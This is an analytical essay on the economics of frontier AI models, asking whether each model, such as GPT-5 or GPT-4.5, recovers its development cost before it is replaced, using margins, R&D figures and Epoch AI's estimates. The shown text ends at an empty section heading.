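# Whether a frontier AI model earns back its development cost before it is replaced

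## The claim that each model pays for itself, and how to test it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models on the market. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, spend billions of dollars developing such a model, sell access to it, and then replace it with a better one, often within months. The replacement has usually cost much more to develop. How long investors can keep paying for larger models depends partly on whether each model's sales cover its development cost before it is replaced.

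*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reported from audited documents that OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025. Anthropic was on course to spend $2.8 billion more cash than it took in that year, according to investor forecasts cited by Fortune. Yet the heads of both companies have said that the losses hide a sound business, and Anthropic's chief executive has argued that each model makes money when viewed as a business of its own.

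These statements can both be true. A company can lose money every year on products that each make money, provided it spends more on the next product than it earns from the current one. An AI company's overall profit or loss can't show whether each of its models makes money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the company's stock-market filing as showing that its cash flow turned positive in the first half of 2026, at $3.9 billion. But a company that slows its spending on new models can report a profit even if none of its models ever earned back its cost.

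### Where the money goes and where it comes from

Development cost is everything a company spends to produce a model: experiments, failed runs, data, research staff and the final training run, which is the single large computation that produces the released model. People often think only of the final run. R&D compute is the computing power used for experiments and training. Inference means running the finished model to answer users. Inference costs rise with use, while the development cost stays the same however many people use the model.

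Companies also sign compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity in future years, often whether or not they use it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's at roughly $800 billion. These commitments aren't tied to any single model, but they set much of what the company will spend on future models.

The income comes mainly from subscriptions, which have a flat monthly price, and from usage fees, which rise with the number of tokens (fragments of words) that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2026 that the company had planned to charge by the task instead, but that customers objected strongly because they did not want opaque pricing, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026). Subscription income is harder to trace to one model than usage fees are, because a ChatGPT subscriber may use several.

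Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving users, mostly inference compute. In 2025 OpenAI's cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, which left $5.57 billion, a gross margin of 43%. Operating margin is the share left after all running costs, so it is hard to interpret without knowing whether those costs include R&D. After sales, marketing and administration ($7.3 billion together) but before R&D, OpenAI's operating margin was about −13%. With the $19.18 billion of R&D included, it was −160%.

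The 43% gross margin may be too high. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and a company can record the cost of the compute that serves them as either a cost of revenue or a marketing expense. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) suspect that press figures for OpenAI's marketing in early 2025 included some of this cost, and they use a gross margin of 33% for the year. This choice affects the gross margin but not the operating margin.

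### What Amodei and Altman said

The best-known version of the per-model claim comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025. The host, Stripe co-founder John Collison, asked him how the model business works when outsiders see only ever larger spending. Amodei gave the example of a company that trains a model for $100 million in 2023, which brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the company also trains a successor for $1 billion, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, and in 2025 it spends $10 billion on the next model. Conventional accounts show a loss of $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025. But if each model were a company, the first two would both have doubled their money.

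Amodei called the example "cartoonish", granted that inference costs something, and asked Collison to assume that the model makes a profit anyway. When Collison suggested that models pay back their cost in nine to twelve months, Amodei declined to make "any specific claims" and would say only that, model by model, the business "looks very viable". The example shows how a company could lose money while its models are profitable, but it is not evidence about any real model, and Amodei has an obvious interest in the answer.

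Amodei also did not say what "cost" covers. He first spoke of what it costs to "train a model", which suggests the final training run, and later of "upfront R&D investment", which suggests the whole development cost. This difference could determine whether a model pays for itself. If the $100 million covered only the final run, and experiments, data and staff cost another $100 million, then $200 million of revenue would only equal the development cost, leaving nothing to pay for inference.

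Altman has made a claim that sounds similar. At a dinner with reporters in San Francisco on 14 August 2025, he said that OpenAI was "profitable on inference" and would be "a very profitable company" without the cost of training, as Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) reported. He added that OpenAI would always be training the next model. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, was also there, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, and may have been less sure. A Hacker News commenter, 827a, quotes a reporter's account of what seems to be the same dinner, in which Altman looked to Lightcap for confirmation and Lightcap replied, "we're pretty close". That is weak evidence by itself, but OpenAI's accounts for the year fit Lightcap's answer better, because the company would still have had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion with no R&D spending. Altman's remark holds if he meant gross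 margin.

In an interview published on 18 December (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*), Altman said that OpenAI would be profitable "way, way earlier" if its training costs were not growing so much. *Sam Altman Explains OpenAI’s Bet On Profitability*, in Search Engine Journal, quotes him as saying that he expected income from inference to outgrow training costs eventually. In July 2026 he argued that even a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue would pay for training large models (龙, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*).

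Sevilla and colleagues attribute to both men the view that each model covers its own R&D. That seems to go beyond what Altman said. He claimed that serving users brings in more than it costs, and that revenue will one day overtake training costs. The first claim requires only a margin above zero. For a model to pay for itself, that margin has to add up to the model's R&D cost before the model is replaced.

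### From revenue to payback

A model's tenure is the time it spends as its developer's leading product. The payback ratio compares what the model earns in that time with what it cost:

payback ratio = (revenue during tenure × gross margin) ÷ development cost

A model has paid for itself if the ratio of its gross profit to its development cost is above 1. Amodei's 2025 example falls short as a test because it uses revenue instead of gross profit. The first model in the example brings in $200 million and cost $100 million to develop, so it appears to double its money. But if the gross margin is 50%, inference takes $100 million of that revenue, and the remaining $100 million only covers the development cost. The ratio is exactly 1, and the model breaks even. At the 43% gross margin in OpenAI's 2025 accounts, the ratio would be about 0.86, and the model would have lost money.

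Amodei gave a fuller version on 13 February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In this version, a model costs $1 billion to develop, brings in $4 billion the next year and needs $1 billion of inference. The gross profit is $3 billion, the gross margin 75% and the payback ratio 3. Amodei again stressed that the numbers were stylised. The new example includes the cost of inference, but it also assumes more generous revenue, at four times the development cost instead of twice. A model that earns r times its development cost in revenue breaks even at a gross margin of 1/r, so the first example needs a margin of 50% and the second only 25%. Even at OpenAI's 43%, the second model would have a payback ratio of 1.7. Much of the disagreement about margins is therefore about how much revenue a given amount of development spending produces.

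### How profitable models can add up to a loss

Let a model cost C to develop, and let it return k times that sum in the following period. In the same period the company develops a successor that costs g times as much, where g is the cost growth factor. The company receives kC and spends gC, so its result for the period is

C × (k − g)

In Amodei's first example, k is 2 and g is 10, so the result is −8C. That is a loss of $800 million when C is $100 million, and $8 billion when C is $1 billion. Once costs stop growing, g is 1 and the result is +C. The table extends the example by one year, assuming costs have stopped growing, and also shows the same company with a gross margin of 50%, where k is 1.

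| Year | Revenue from the current model | Development of the next | Result if inference is free (k = 2) | Result at a 50% gross margin (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million | −$900 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion | −$9 billion |
| 2026, costs level off | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion | 0 |

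Until 2025, both companies report losses that grow roughly tenfold a year, and an outsider who saw only the totals might well explain them the same way. In 2026 the first company earns back everything it has lost since 2023, plus $1.1 billion. The second stops losing money but never recovers the $10 billion it has lost. Because growth in spending can make a good business and a mediocre one report similar losses, k has to be measured rather than inferred from the pattern of losses.

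When k is between 1 and g, as in the situation Amodei describes, every model pays for itself but the company still loses money. When k is below 1, the models don't pay for themselves, but the company can still report a profit in a period when it cuts development spending far enough. If k is 0.8 and g is 0.5, for example, it reports a profit of 0.3C.

The levelled-off case is important to Amodei's argument because that is where the profits are supposed to appear. He gave Patel the example of a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, split evenly between training and inference, and has revenue of $150 billion. Its gross profit is $100 billion and its development cost is $50 billion, so it makes $50 billion. Here k is 2 and g is 1. With compute split evenly, the company is profitable whenever its gross margin exceeds 50%. Patel objected that a company would lose its margins if it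 ever stopped developing new models, but in Amodei's example development continues and only stops growing.

A constant k is a strong assumption. If each model costs ten times as much as the last, each must also bring in ten times the revenue. Dubach points out in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that the example depends on customers continuing to pay that much more for each improvement. Amodei acknowledged on Cheeky Pint that if models stopped getting better, a company might have spent a lot of money once and got nothing for it. In that case, k would fall sharply for the newest model, which is also the most expensive one.

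Actual spending has not grown tenfold a year either, at least at OpenAI. Its R&D grew by a factor of about 2.5, from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to the accounts Zitron published. If we assume, very crudely, that each year's R&D produced the models that earned the next year's gross profit, then k was about 0.7 (2025 gross profit of $5.57 billion divided by 2024 R&D of $7.81 billion). Had k been 2, gross profit in 2025 would have fallen short of that year's R&D by about $3.6 billion, but the actual shortfall was $13.6 billion. Calendar years are a poor stand-in for models, and some of the 2024 research will keep bringing in money for years. Still, growth in R&D does not seem to explain the whole loss.

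### Margin, development cost and tenure

Three quantities determine the payback ratio of a real model, and all three are disputed. Estimates of gross margin differ partly because people account for some costs differently, such as compute for free users, and partly because prices and inference costs keep changing.

There is no clear rule for which expenses count towards a model's development cost. A failed experiment may still lead researchers to a design that works, and research for one model is often useful for the next. The same model can look several times as expensive under a broad definition as under a narrow one.

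Amodei's examples may obscure tenure more than the other quantities, because they give every model a full year of sales. If the first model's $200 million in sales is spread evenly over twelve months, at a gross margin of 50%, it earns about $8.3 million a month after inference and needs all twelve months to recover its $100 million cost. If a rival or a successor displaces it after four months, its payback ratio is one third. Dubach expects open-source competitors to shorten the period in which a model can command a high price. Sevilla and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 a tenure of four months and estimate that it did not recover its cost. They had to estimate all three quantities because the figures available to them covered OpenAI as a whole, not its separate models.

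## Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5

Sevilla and colleagues used press reports, company statements and visa filings to estimate whether GPT-5 paid for itself. They published the estimate in January 2026 and revised it on 6 March, after receiving new information and comments from people familiar with the matter. They now estimate that GPT-5 brought in about $2 billion of gross profit before it was replaced, and that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D in the four months before its launch. The payback ratio is therefore about 0.4, or 0.35 with less rounding.

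### Why the study uses a bundle

Because only company-wide figures are available, the study uses a "GPT-5 bundle", meaning everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its leading model. The bundle includes ChatGPT subscriptions, the API (which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software), the older model GPT-4o and the update GPT-5.1. It covers the 127 days from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 to GPT-5.2's release on 11 December.

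Epoch AI treats GPT-5.2 as GPT-5's successor because it has a different knowledge cutoff and apparently a new architecture, so it may rest on a different base model. Epoch AI had at first considered it just another update, as the name suggests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had also arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, and GPT-5.2 reportedly came out of a "code red" effort at OpenAI to respond to competitors.

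The bundle probably makes GPT-5's finances look better than they were. It counts revenue from customers who would have kept paying for GPT-4o, but the study's development cost excludes GPT-4o's.

### Revenue, inference and other running costs

OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July 2025 and was about $1.7 billion at the end of the year. Assuming exponential growth in between, Sevilla and colleagues estimate that revenue averaged nearly $1.5 billion a month during GPT-5's tenure and totaled about $6.1 billion. A smooth curve through exactly those two points gives closer to $5.6 billion, so their total may be slightly high.

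For inference they started from the whole year. Their 33% gross margin for 2025 came from The Information, a technology news site. On revenue of $13.1 billion, it implies about $8.8 billion of inference. The authors then assumed that inference costs rose and fell with revenue:

$8.8 billion × (6.1 ÷ 13.1) ≈ $4.1 billion

Servers, networking and similar costs add $0.2 billion. That leaves a gross profit of $1.8 billion and a gross margin of about 30%, with a 90% interval of 25% to 45%.

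The 30% is therefore the margin for the whole year with a small adjustment. The study has no separate evidence that GPT-5 was cheaper or more expensive to run than earlier models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled in 2025, partly because demand exceeded expectations and the company had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice. If OpenAI bought most of that capacity late in the year, GPT-5's margin was lower than the 2025 average.

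Staff are the next largest cost. Epoch AI assumes 3,500 employees with an average base salary of $310,000, plus 40% in benefits. It assigns 40% of the total to running models because about 40% of compute goes to inference. On this basis, salaries and benefits come to $0.2 billion over 127 days. OpenAI also gave its employees $6 billion of stock in 2025. Epoch AI places 42% of it within GPT-5's tenure and assigns 40% of that to running models, which adds $1 billion. Marketing comes to $0.5 billion, and legal, office and administrative costs to $0.2 billion.

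These costs total about $6.2 billion, slightly more than revenue. Epoch AI also ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The median operating margin before R&D was −5%, with a 90% interval of −30% to 10%. The margin depends a good deal on what share of staff costs is assigned to running models. If that share were only 20%, the margin would be about 8%. The payback ratio doesn't depend on this split in the same way, because it uses gross profit.

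### Microsoft's share of revenue

These costs exclude the share of revenue, reportedly 20%, that OpenAI pays Microsoft under a partnership that began in 2019. For the GPT-5 bundle, that share would be about $1.2 billion, which would reduce gross profit to $0.6 billion and the payback ratio to about 0.12.

Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that standard accounting would count OpenAI's payment to Microsoft as a cost of revenue. They exclude it because it reflects how the two companies divide the proceeds, and so has little bearing on whether frontier models in general can pay for themselves. Microsoft also shared some of its revenue with OpenAI.

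Leaving out OpenAI's payments to Microsoft seems reasonable, although part of them is relevant to other developers. Microsoft provided money and compute in return, and a developer without such a partner would have to pay for these in some other way. The terms announced in April 2026 make the payments look more like a return to an investor. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, they continue at the same percentage through 2030 but now have a total cap, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share. A source told CNBC that the rate is 20% (Quartz, 2026), and the cap is $38 billion according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. At 20%, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue and owe nothing on later sales.

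### The development cost

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on R&D in 2025: $8.3 billion on R&D compute, $4.6 billion on staff, $1 billion on data, $0.6 billion on other computing and $0.4 billion on offices and administration. As GPT-5's development cost, it counts only what OpenAI spent between 16 April, when OpenAI released its earlier reasoning model o3, and GPT-5's launch on 7 August. Epoch AI calls this calculation illustrative.

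Epoch AI assumes that R&D spending grew 2.3-fold over the year and assigns 35% of the annual total, or $5.25 billion, to this period. That share looks too high, because the period makes up 31% of the year and falls mostly in the first half, when spending was still below the annual average. If spending grew smoothly at the stated rate, the period's share would be about 29%, or $4.3 billion. That lower figure raises the payback ratio to 0.43, so GPT-5 still recovers less than half of its development cost.

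### Free users and the March revision

The January version of the study put the gross margin near 48%, which would mean a gross profit of about $2.9 billion and a payback ratio of about 0.56 on a development cost of $5.25 billion. The March revision raised the estimate for inference and lowered the one for marketing.

In a February discussion of the study, *X-raying OpenAI's unit economics*, Petrovic explained that the original marketing estimate came from press figures of $1 billion for 2024 and $2 billion for the first half of 2025. Another report gave only $300 million for 2024. The authors suspected that free users' compute explained the gap, so they scaled the $300 million up in line with revenue, which gives about $0.5 billion for GPT-5's tenure. They describe marketing as the item they are least sure of.

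Serving free users costs enough to change the result. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but only 50 million paying subscribers, according to Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*. Sevilla and colleagues infer from press reports that serving free users cost about $4 billion in 2025, while PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimates $2.9 billion. If OpenAI counted this cost as marketing, its 2025 gross margin would rise from 33% to 63% using the $4 billion figure, or to 55% using PitchBook's.

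This helps explain why the press has also reported much higher margins. The Information reported that OpenAI's "compute margin" rose from 35% in January 2024 to 52% at the end of 2024 and about 70% in October 2025. Fortune (2025) describes it as an internal measure that subtracts only the cost of running models for paying users. Cheaper computing power, more efficient models and a more expensive subscription tier helped raise it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins*. At a 70% margin, the GPT-5 bundle would have earned $4.3 billion, for a payback ratio of 0.81. With the lower development cost of $4.3 billion, it would have almost exactly broken even.

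The cost of serving free users is arguably a marketing expense, since some of them later subscribe, but OpenAI has to keep paying it. PitchBook reports that 41% of subscribers leave within a year, so the company constantly needs new ones, and the free service is one way to find them. A payback ratio that excludes this cost is too high, wherever it appears in the accounts.

### What the audited accounts change

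OpenAI's audited accounts, which Zitron published in June 2026, provide a check on these inputs. The Financial Times verified them, and its account, as summarised by Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, gives the same totals. Revenue was almost exactly what Sevilla and colleagues had assumed, but R&D spending was $19.18 billion, about $4 billion more than their estimate. If 29% of that was spent in the four months before launch, development cost about $5.5 billion.

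The gross margin is harder to check. The accounts show it rising from 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, whereas the figures in The Information show a fall from 40% to 33%. Microsoft's share and the compute for free users might explain the difference. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, OpenAI reports its revenue before deducting Microsoft's 20%, so the payment should appear among its costs. If about $2.6 billion of the $7.5 billion cost of revenue went to Microsoft, the remaining $4.9 billion would be close to the $4.5 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on serving paying users. The compute for free users would then have to be recorded elsewhere, probably under marketing. Removing Microsoft's share from the cost of revenue and adding $4 billion for free users gives a gross margin of 32%, close to the reported 33%.

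Other evidence suggests that OpenAI counts free users' compute as a cost of revenue rather than as marketing. Obsolete quotes a report that OpenAI does this by default. Of OpenAI's $17.2 billion in expenses to Microsoft, its main cloud provider, only $527 million is under sales and marketing. If OpenAI counted free users' compute as marketing, other cloud providers would have had to supply most of it. The accounts don't settle how OpenAI classifies this compute, but even a 43% margin would leave GPT-5 well short of paying for itself.

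### What it would have taken to break even

GPT-5 needed a gross margin of 86% on its $6.1 billion of revenue to recover its development cost of $5.25 billion (5.25 ÷ 6.1). Software companies typically have margins of 60% to 80%. The table shows the payback ratio for several margins and development costs, with revenue held at $6.1 billion.

| Gross margin | Development cost $4.3 billion (29% of estimated R&D) | Development cost $5.25 billion (35% of estimated R&D) | Development cost $5.5 billion (29% of audited R&D) |
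|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (low end of the interval) | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 30% (central estimate) | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 43% (audited accounts) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 70% (paying users only) | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Margin needed to break even | 70% | 86% | 90% |

A longer tenure would have been a more realistic way to break even. At a gross margin of 30%, GPT-5 needed $17.5 billion of revenue to cover $5.25 billion (5.25 ÷ 0.30). At its average of about $1.46 billion a month, that would have taken twelve months. But monthly revenue started at $1.1 billion and was growing by about 11% a month, and at that rate the total would have passed $17.5 billion in the tenth month. GPT-5 might have paid back its cost in the nine to twelve months that Collison had suggested to Amodei if it had stayed in the lead for long enough.

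Sevilla and colleagues also checked whether the result depends on ending the bundle at GPT-5.2. In its first three months as the default model, GPT-5.2 added about $2 billion of gross profit, which brought the total to about $4 billion. If developing it took at least two more months of R&D at over $1 billion a month, the combined cost was over $7 billion and the payback ratio was at most about 0.57. They thought three more months might be enough to break even. If revenue had kept growing at 11% a month and the gross margin had stayed at a third, those months would have added about $2.6 billion, for a total of $6.6 billion. That would be close to break-even unless the actual cost was well above $7 billion.

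Epoch AI discloses commercial relationships with several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and says the companies did not review or endorse the study. These ties are unlikely to explain the result, because it contradicts what the companies' chief executives have suggested.

The result applies less clearly to companies other than OpenAI. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that gross margins of 30% to 40% may be typical of the industry, because Anthropic projected about 40% for 2025. However, according to a column in The Information on the coding company Cursor, quoted by Obsolete, Anthropic lists inference for non-paying users separately, outside its cost of revenue. OpenAI's 33% margin counts that inference as a cost, so the two figures are not comparable. Without it, OpenAI's margin would be about 63%, so Anthropic may have earned considerably less than OpenAI on each dollar from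 paying customers in 2025.

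## Which costs and which months belong to one model

Sevilla and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 did not pay for itself depends on which R&D costs and which months of income they assigned to it. They acknowledge that there is "no conceptually clean way" to assign part of OpenAI's R&D to one model. Other choices are also defensible, and some reverse the result.

### Final runs and the research behind them

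The narrowest definition of development cost includes only the final training run. A broader one includes all R&D since the company's previous major release, as the GPT-5 estimate does. The broadest also includes earlier research that the model relies on, failed experiments, and older models whose methods it reuses.

The definitions give very different answers because final runs are a small part of R&D. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI had divided its compute in 2024. According to press reports of investor documents, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference that year. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, which it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two. On that assumption, OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024 and $5 billion on R&D compute in total.

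Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced up to the end of March 2025 cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other R&D work.

Most of the $500 million seems to have gone on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated its final run from the number of chips, the length of the run and the price of renting a chip:

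cost = chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI estimated one model's training cost from ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the three lowest values gives $130 million, and multiplying the three highest gives $1.2 billion. The geometric midpoints give about $390 million. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated how many arithmetic operations training took and converted these into chip-hours.

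The investor documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The two-year assumption is also a guess, but it makes little difference. Final runs made up 8% of R&D compute if OpenAI was spreading the cost of its research compute over three years, and 12% if the $1 billion was the whole cost.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in R&D compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. These percentages leave out staff, data and offices, which Epoch AI estimates made up almost half of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2025, so the final run is an even smaller share of the full development cost.

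The table applies the three definitions to GPT-5, using the gross profit of $1.8 billion from Epoch AI's estimate.

| What counts as GPT-5's development cost | Cost | Payback ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs only (10% of OpenAI's estimated R&D compute for all of 2025) | $0.8 billion | 2.2 |
| All R&D between the releases of o3 and GPT-5 | $4.3–5.5 billion | 0.33–0.43 |
| All R&D from January 2024 to GPT-5's release | about $17 billion | 0.1 |

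GPT-5 easily earns back its cost under the first definition, even though the first row counts a full year of final runs against it, but not under the second. The executives' claim that each model pays for itself and the finding that GPT-5 did not can therefore both be true if the executives mean training costs in the narrow sense. If about a third of the R&D spending since o3 is attributed to GPT-5, the model breaks even.

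The narrow definition is useful to a company that has already paid for the experiments and must decide whether to go ahead with the final run. It is much less useful to an investor, because OpenAI could not have trained GPT-5 without the experiments.

The broadest definition instead counts too much. Research from 2024 also went into o1, o3 and the updates to GPT-4o. Counting the full cost of that research toward each model would make their combined development costs more than OpenAI spent. The cost has to be divided among the models that used the research, but nobody outside OpenAI, and perhaps nobody inside it, has the information to do that.

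### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 probably did not earn back its development cost under any of the three definitions. OpenAI released it in February 2025 and withdrew it from its API that July. Under the narrow definition, the easiest to meet, it cost about $390 million. At the 33% gross margin that Epoch AI uses for 2025, it needed $1.2 billion of revenue to recover that, or about $240 million a month over five months. OpenAI's revenue from all its products only passed $1 billion a month in July. It seems unlikely that one expensive model, sold alongside several cheaper ones, brought in around a quarter of the total.

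Under the second definition, "R&D since the previous release", GPT-4.5's development covers less than a month, because OpenAI had released o3-mini on 31 January 2025. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-4.5's final training run had probably ended in September 2024. The definition would therefore leave out that run, the most expensive part of producing the model, and include those few weeks of research, which were mostly for other models. Counting from the previous release works only when a company develops its models one after another, and OpenAI was developing several at once.

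The definition of development cost can change which of two models was more expensive. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, but its total development probably used more, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

How bad an investment GPT-4.5 was depends on what OpenAI did with it afterwards. If OpenAI used the model's outputs to train later models, or applied what it had learned from such a large run, then part of the $390 million is a cost of those later models. OpenAI has not published figures showing how large that part is, so an outsider can't tell whether a model that failed as a product was still worth building as research.

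### Replacement by a successor and by a rival

Tenure raises a similar problem, because the payback ratio treats a model's income as over whether the developer replaces the model or customers leave for a competitor. When OpenAI moves ChatGPT subscribers from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, it keeps their subscription revenue, which then counts towards GPT-5.2. It loses that revenue if they leave for Google's Gemini.

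Both a competitor and OpenAI itself played a part in GPT-5's replacement. Sevilla and colleagues attribute its short tenure to competition, specifically from Gemini 3 Pro. But OpenAI replaced GPT-5 in ChatGPT with another of its own models, and its revenue rose throughout the period. If Gemini took customers from OpenAI, new ones more than made up for them. Competition hurt OpenAI more clearly by making it release a successor sooner, which left less time to earn back what it had spent on GPT-5.

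Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to their rivals. That summer, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 35% in part of a quarter after it launched GPT-5.6, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*.

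The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic also cut off customers who had been breaking its usage policy and had produced 5% to 7% of its revenue (Armstrong, 2026, *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?*). As Anthropic lost ground, its sales grew more slowly but did not fall. In a market growing this fast, a company can lose many customers to a rival and still report record revenue.

### Does a model have a six-month half-life?

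Anthropic's stock-market filing gives a rare breakdown of revenue between newer and older models. Armstrong and Azhar (2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*) both report that versions released in the six months to 30 September 2026 produced more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. Armstrong concludes that frontier models are "an asset with a six-month half-life".

Taken literally, a six-month half-life means that a model's revenue falls by half every six months. But a company whose revenue is growing quickly will earn most of it from new versions even if revenue from the old ones doesn't fall. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second (Williams 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*) and $17 billion in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

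These figures allow a rough test. If growth was smooth, Anthropic was earning about $7.4 billion a quarter at the end of March, all of it from versions that were at least six months old by the end of September. If those versions had kept all that revenue, they would have earned 43% of the third-quarter total, and newer versions 57%. The table shows the newer versions' share for different half-lives of the older versions' revenue, calculated at the middle of the third quarter, four and a half months after the end of March.

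| Half-life of the older versions' revenue | Newer versions' share if total revenue is flat | Newer versions' share at Anthropic's growth |
|---|---|---|
| No decline | 0% | 57% |
| 12 months | 23% | 66% |
| 6 months | 41% | 74% |
| 4 months | 54% | 80% |
| 2 months | 79% | 91% |

Growth accounts for much but not all of the 80%. The older versions must have lost half their revenue in about four months or less, so Armstrong's six months may be too long. But if Anthropic was earning only $6 billion a quarter at the end of March, the half-life could be as long as five and a half months.

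Much of the revenue that older versions of Claude lost probably moved to newer versions, a shift that does not reduce Anthropic's total sales. Armstrong reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were now paying nine times as much, so they were clearly not leaving. The figure covers only "qualified customers" and leaves out individual subscribers.

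Some of the newer versions may also share a base model, the large network that a company trains first and then refines. If Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were refinements of the same base, customers who switched between them were still using most of what Anthropic had paid to develop. The 80% figure would be just as high, even though the base had lost no revenue. Denain and Wu count the cost of a shared base model only once. A fair payback ratio would also have to combine the revenue from all the versions built on it.

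So the disclosure is good evidence that version numbers have short lives. It is weak evidence that development spending loses its value as quickly.

### How fast rivals catch up and prices fall

A better measure of how long a model's advantage lasts is the time that competitors need to match it. The cheapest competitors are usually open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI was three months, so the gap has not been closing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets about 4.4 months from a different measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete. On 3 December 2026 the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are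 Open-Weight Models?*

The lag is longer for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Interconnects AI cautions that standardised tests run models in a very simple setup, without the coding tools that customers use. Still, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that recent open models can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

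Open-weight developers may catch up quickly because they can skip much of the research. Most R&D compute goes to finding out what works, and a follower can learn some of that from published papers or from the leading models themselves. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax, which spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic. Z.ai fits the pattern less well, and three companies are too few to establish one. But if the explanation is right, the costs that the broader definitions add to the narrow one are those a rival can most easily avoid.

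Competition also lowers the price of any fixed level of ability. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites an Epoch AI finding that this price falls by a median factor of 50 a year, with a range of 9 to 900 depending on the task. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) uses a factor of 10. In Dubach's own example, the price of matching the original GPT-4 on hard science questions fell from $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.10 three years later, a factor of about 7 a year. If prices fall by a factor of 7 to 50 a year, a model that has led for four months faces competitors charging between a quarter and a half of its original price for the same ability. Its developer can match their prices and keep its margin only if its inference costs fall as fast.

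Customers pay extra for the newest models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models, Nicolas finds that closed models cost 6.2 times as much per token as open ones in October 2026, up from 4.3 times in January. Closed models accounted for 30% of paid tokens but 72% of spending. Yet their average price fell by more than half over the same months. Nicolas argues that customers pay the premium for whichever model is ahead, and that Anthropic and OpenAI keep it by releasing a new model about every eight weeks.

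A developer loses more when a rival catches up if its customers can leave easily. Dubach argues that switching models means changing two lines of code. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within a year or so but switching stays hard, because large customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into their own systems. Both are probably right about different customers. A customer on OpenRouter can switch in minutes, and the high share of open models there suggests that many do. A bank that has approved one supplier and trained its programmers on that supplier's tools will move more slowly, and will probably take the supplier's next model before it considers anyone else's.

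### When a model family is the better unit

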